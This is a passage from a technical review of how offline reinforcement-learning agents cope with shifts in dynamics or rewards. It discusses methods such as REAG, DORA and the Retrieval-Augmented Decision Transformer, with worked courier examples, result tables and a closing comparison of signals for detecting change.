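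Wu and colleagues did not test their rule after a shift, when it could make the agent adapt more slowly. In the two-trip version of the courier log, with the payments visible, suppose an agent takes route A and receives 1, a sign of the new regime. A history that includes this payment matches only records in which the second trip earned at most 6. A history without it also matches old records, in which the second trip earned 10. The rule selects the history with the higher estimate, which leaves out the one observation that reveals the shift, and the agent takes A again. The published model doesn't receive rewards as input, so it would not detect a change in pay unless the observations changed too.

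### Correcting old returns for new dynamics

Wang and colleagues' method, REAG (revised in March 2026), addresses a known change in dynamics. It uses a large log from a source environment and a small one from a target environment. The environments share a reward function, but actions have different effects in each. REAG keeps the source trajectories and replaces their return labels with estimates of the return the same behaviour would get in the target environment. It then trains a return-conditioned model on both logs.

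One variant matches the mean and spread of returns for each situation and action:

ψ(g) = μ_T + (σ_T / σ_S) · (g − μ_S),

where g is the recorded return-to-go, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, and S and T stand for source and target. Suppose a bridge closes and the detour leaves time for fewer deliveries. River trips used to average 9 euros with a standard deviation of 2, and now average 3 with a standard deviation of 1. An old river trip that earned 11 was one standard deviation above average, so its new label is 4. Ring-road trips, which the closure doesn't affect, keep their labels. A request for 7 euros then leads to the ring road.

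Wang and colleagues estimate the means by training a value-learning algorithm on each log. For the standard deviations, they use the spread of estimated values across several possible actions, although the formula requires the spread of returns after one action. They also limit the ratio σ_T/σ_S, because extreme values can make training unstable.

The other variant adjusts each reward before adding up the return:

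r′ = r + η · [log P_T(s′ | s, a) − log P_S(s′ | s, a)],

where P_T and P_S are the probabilities of the recorded next situation s′ in the two environments, and η sets the strength of the correction. If crossing the bridge succeeded 90% of the time before the closure and succeeds 1% of the time now, a recorded crossing loses 4.5 euros when η is 1. Two classifiers, trained to distinguish source data from target data, estimate the difference between the log probabilities.

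The guarantee covers an idealised form of the method that matches the whole distribution of returns exactly. It requires that:

- The same behaviour policy produced both logs.
- The target environment is nearly deterministic, and the requested return is common enough there.
- The source log covers the situations that matter in the target. No situation may be more than κ times as common in the target as in the source.

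Under these and some technical conditions, corrected source data can substitute for missing target data. The part of the error bound that reflects limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of trajectories, but grows with κ. With ten source trajectories for every target trajectory, that part is 55% of what it would be without source data if κ is 1, but the benefit disappears if κ is 2. The exact correction is the hardest requirement to meet, because it depends on knowing the target's returns well, and the user lacks target data.

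In the experiments, the source robots had half the normal body mass or random noise in their movements, and the target robots were normal. The table shows the Decision Transformer's scores for the walking robot after the change in mass.

| Behaviour in the data | Small target log | Plus uncorrected source log | Plus source log corrected by mean and spread | Full target log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
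| Half-trained agent | 67.3 | 78.8 | 80.9 | 79.7 |
| Practice runs | 34.5 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 68.5 |
| Half-trained and expert agents | 107.2 | 84.4 | 88.2 | 108.6 |

With practice runs, the source data more than doubled the score even without correction. With the expert mix, it lowered the score by 23 points, and the correction recovered only 4 of them. Discarding the source data would therefore be the best available choice with the expert mix but a poor one with practice runs, although the change in dynamics is the same.

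The mean-and-spread variant raised the score in 42 of 54 comparisons, and the reward variant in 33. The comparisons covered three robots, two kinds of change, three datasets and three model types. The Decision Transformer's average score rose from 62.5 to 65.8 with the mean-and-spread variant and to 64.2 with the reward variant. Many of the individual differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Performance fell in further tests with larger changes in dynamics, but the mean-and-spread variant was more robust.

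That variant might also work after a change in rewards, although Wang and colleagues assume that rewards stay the same. In the log of 1,000 trips, relabelling each old trip with the new average return for its route would change old A trips from 10 to 1 and old B trips from 2 to 6. A request for 6 would then match 230 trips instead of 50, all on B. The reward variant couldn't do this, because its correction is zero when the dynamics are unchanged. In either case, someone must know when the change happened, split the log at that point and collect new trips on both routes.

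Other methods filter the source data by how well it fits the target dynamics. Wang and colleagues describe H2O, which penalises value estimates where the dynamics differ greatly, and IGDF, which selects individual source transitions to share. They rank 22 algorithms, including these two, and report the best results for QT combined with the mean-and-spread correction.

### Inferring the current dynamics

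An agent can also infer the dynamics as it acts, without a separate target log. *Debiased Offline Representation Learning for Fast Online Adaptation in Non-stationary Dynamics* presents one such method, DORA. A network compresses the last eight steps into a code of two numbers, which the policy receives along with the current situation. The training data comes from many environments that differ in physical parameters such as gravity.

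One part of the training loss trains the network to give similar codes to trajectories from the same environment and dissimilar codes to trajectories from different environments. Another part discourages the code from changing when the next recorded action arrives, so that the code depends less on who was acting. Otherwise, the network might recognise an environment by the habits of the agent that recorded the data. For example, if only one cautious rider worked while the bridge was closed, cautious riding could look like evidence of a closed bridge.

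In the tests where conditions changed without warning during a run, DORA did best on five of six tasks. On a running robot with changing gravity, it scored 71.6, compared with 65.4 for the next best method and 23.5 for Prompt-DT. The comparison with Prompt-DT is somewhat unfair because the test did not provide the example trajectory that this model is designed to use.

The code followed almost every change in the two tasks where the researchers tracked it. Histories of 4, 8 and 16 steps gave similar results. The trade-off between delay and noise may be mild here because a few physical movements reveal a lot about the dynamics, whereas a single courier payment may reveal little.

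DORA also shows that a short window doesn't have to cause over-forgetting. Although its context contains only eight steps, its weights retain what it learned about many environments. If an earlier level of gravity returns, the recent steps should again produce the matching code, and the policy can respond without relearning. This works only for conditions similar to those in training. The network also receives no rewards, so it can't detect a new pay scheme if the streets stay the same.

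### Retrieving past trajectories

An agent with an external memory can store far more experience than fits in its context and select a few relevant pieces for each decision. Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, add such a memory to a Decision Transformer. Their method has four steps:

1. After each episode, store short segments of it, each with a numerical code that summarises its states, actions and rewards.
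2. Before each action, compute the same kind of code for the most recent steps and find the stored segments with the most similar codes.
3. Rank these candidates by similarity plus α times the total return of the episode they came from, with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
4. Give the best few to the model, which combines them with its recent history to predict an action.

On grid tasks, the method used a context of 50 steps and outperformed Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which received two whole episodes. On robot tasks and video games, it also scored higher on new tasks, but none of the methods improved with experience.

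The memory starts empty for each new task and the task doesn't change, so all retrieved experience is valid. If the task did shift, the ranking could favour obsolete experience. Suppose a rider's memory contains an old trip on A that earned 10, a new trip on A that earned 1 and a new trip on B that earned 6. The rider sees the same thing before every choice, so each trip gets 1 point for similarity to the present. With α = 1, adding the scaled returns gives totals of 2 for the old trip, 1 for the new trip on A and 1.56 for the trip on B. The obsolete trip therefore ranks first, and the new trip on A, which is the best evidence that A no longer earns much, ranks last.

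Schmied and colleagues include rewards in the codes, so similarity could help if the recent steps contained informative rewards. But they designed the method partly for tasks with sparse rewards, where most short segments contain none. Run and Ding warn that similarity, high return and recency can each fail when used as the only retrieval rule, and suggest combining observations, actions, rewards, time and an estimate of the regime.

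Very similar memories can have opposite effects on an agent. In a household task in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), an agent had to examine an alarm clock under a lamp. Two memories had the same starting situation, available actions and recorded action, but one presented walking to the desk as the next action and the other presented it as already done. The first made the agent more likely to walk to the desk, while the second made it look around instead. This shows that searching by situation alone may not separate a helpful memory from a harmful one, though it doesn't test obsolete memories because the conditions never changed.

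*MemTransfer* (2026) tests how agents given four demonstrations of each task behave after a route is blocked. Agents with the full demonstrations followed the blocked route 71% of the time, compared with 65% for agents with only working memory and no past experience, so the demonstrations can't account for most of this behaviour. They also seemed to help agents recover, as the recovery rate was 30.5% with them and 11.8% without. Deleting them because one section of the route was invalid would have removed useful information about the rest of the task. Summaries were less helpful, since agents that used them often followed the blocked route and seldom recovered.

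As of October 2026, no known study has applied Run and Ding's test for retrieval contamination to the Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer. The test compares similarity search with search among valid memories only. The table compares the signals as the methods above use them. Its entries on over-forgetting are mostly inferred from how the methods work, because few of the experiments reintroduced an old regime.

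| Signal | Changes it can detect | New data needed | Risk of over-forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, with a window or discounting | None directly; new evidence gradually replaces old | Enough to outweigh the old data | High if regimes return |
| A sudden difference in results, followed by a restart | Abrupt changes that affect the measured results | A few results, or more if they are noisy | High; a false alarm also deletes valid data |
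| Highest estimated return, as in the Elastic Decision Transformer | None directly; may drop the evidence of a shift | None | Low for old regimes, but recent evidence may be lost |
| Return labels corrected for new dynamics | None; the user must already know of the change | A separate log from the new environment | Low, because all trajectories remain, but a return to the old regime requires the old labels |
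| Dynamics inferred from recent steps | Changes in dynamics similar to those in training | About eight steps in the robot tests | Low for regimes covered in training |
| Similarity to the present situation | Changes visible in the recent steps | Recent steps that reveal the change, and stored examples from the current regime | Low while the memory keeps old records |
| High past return | None | None | Low for old successes, high for failures that reveal a change |
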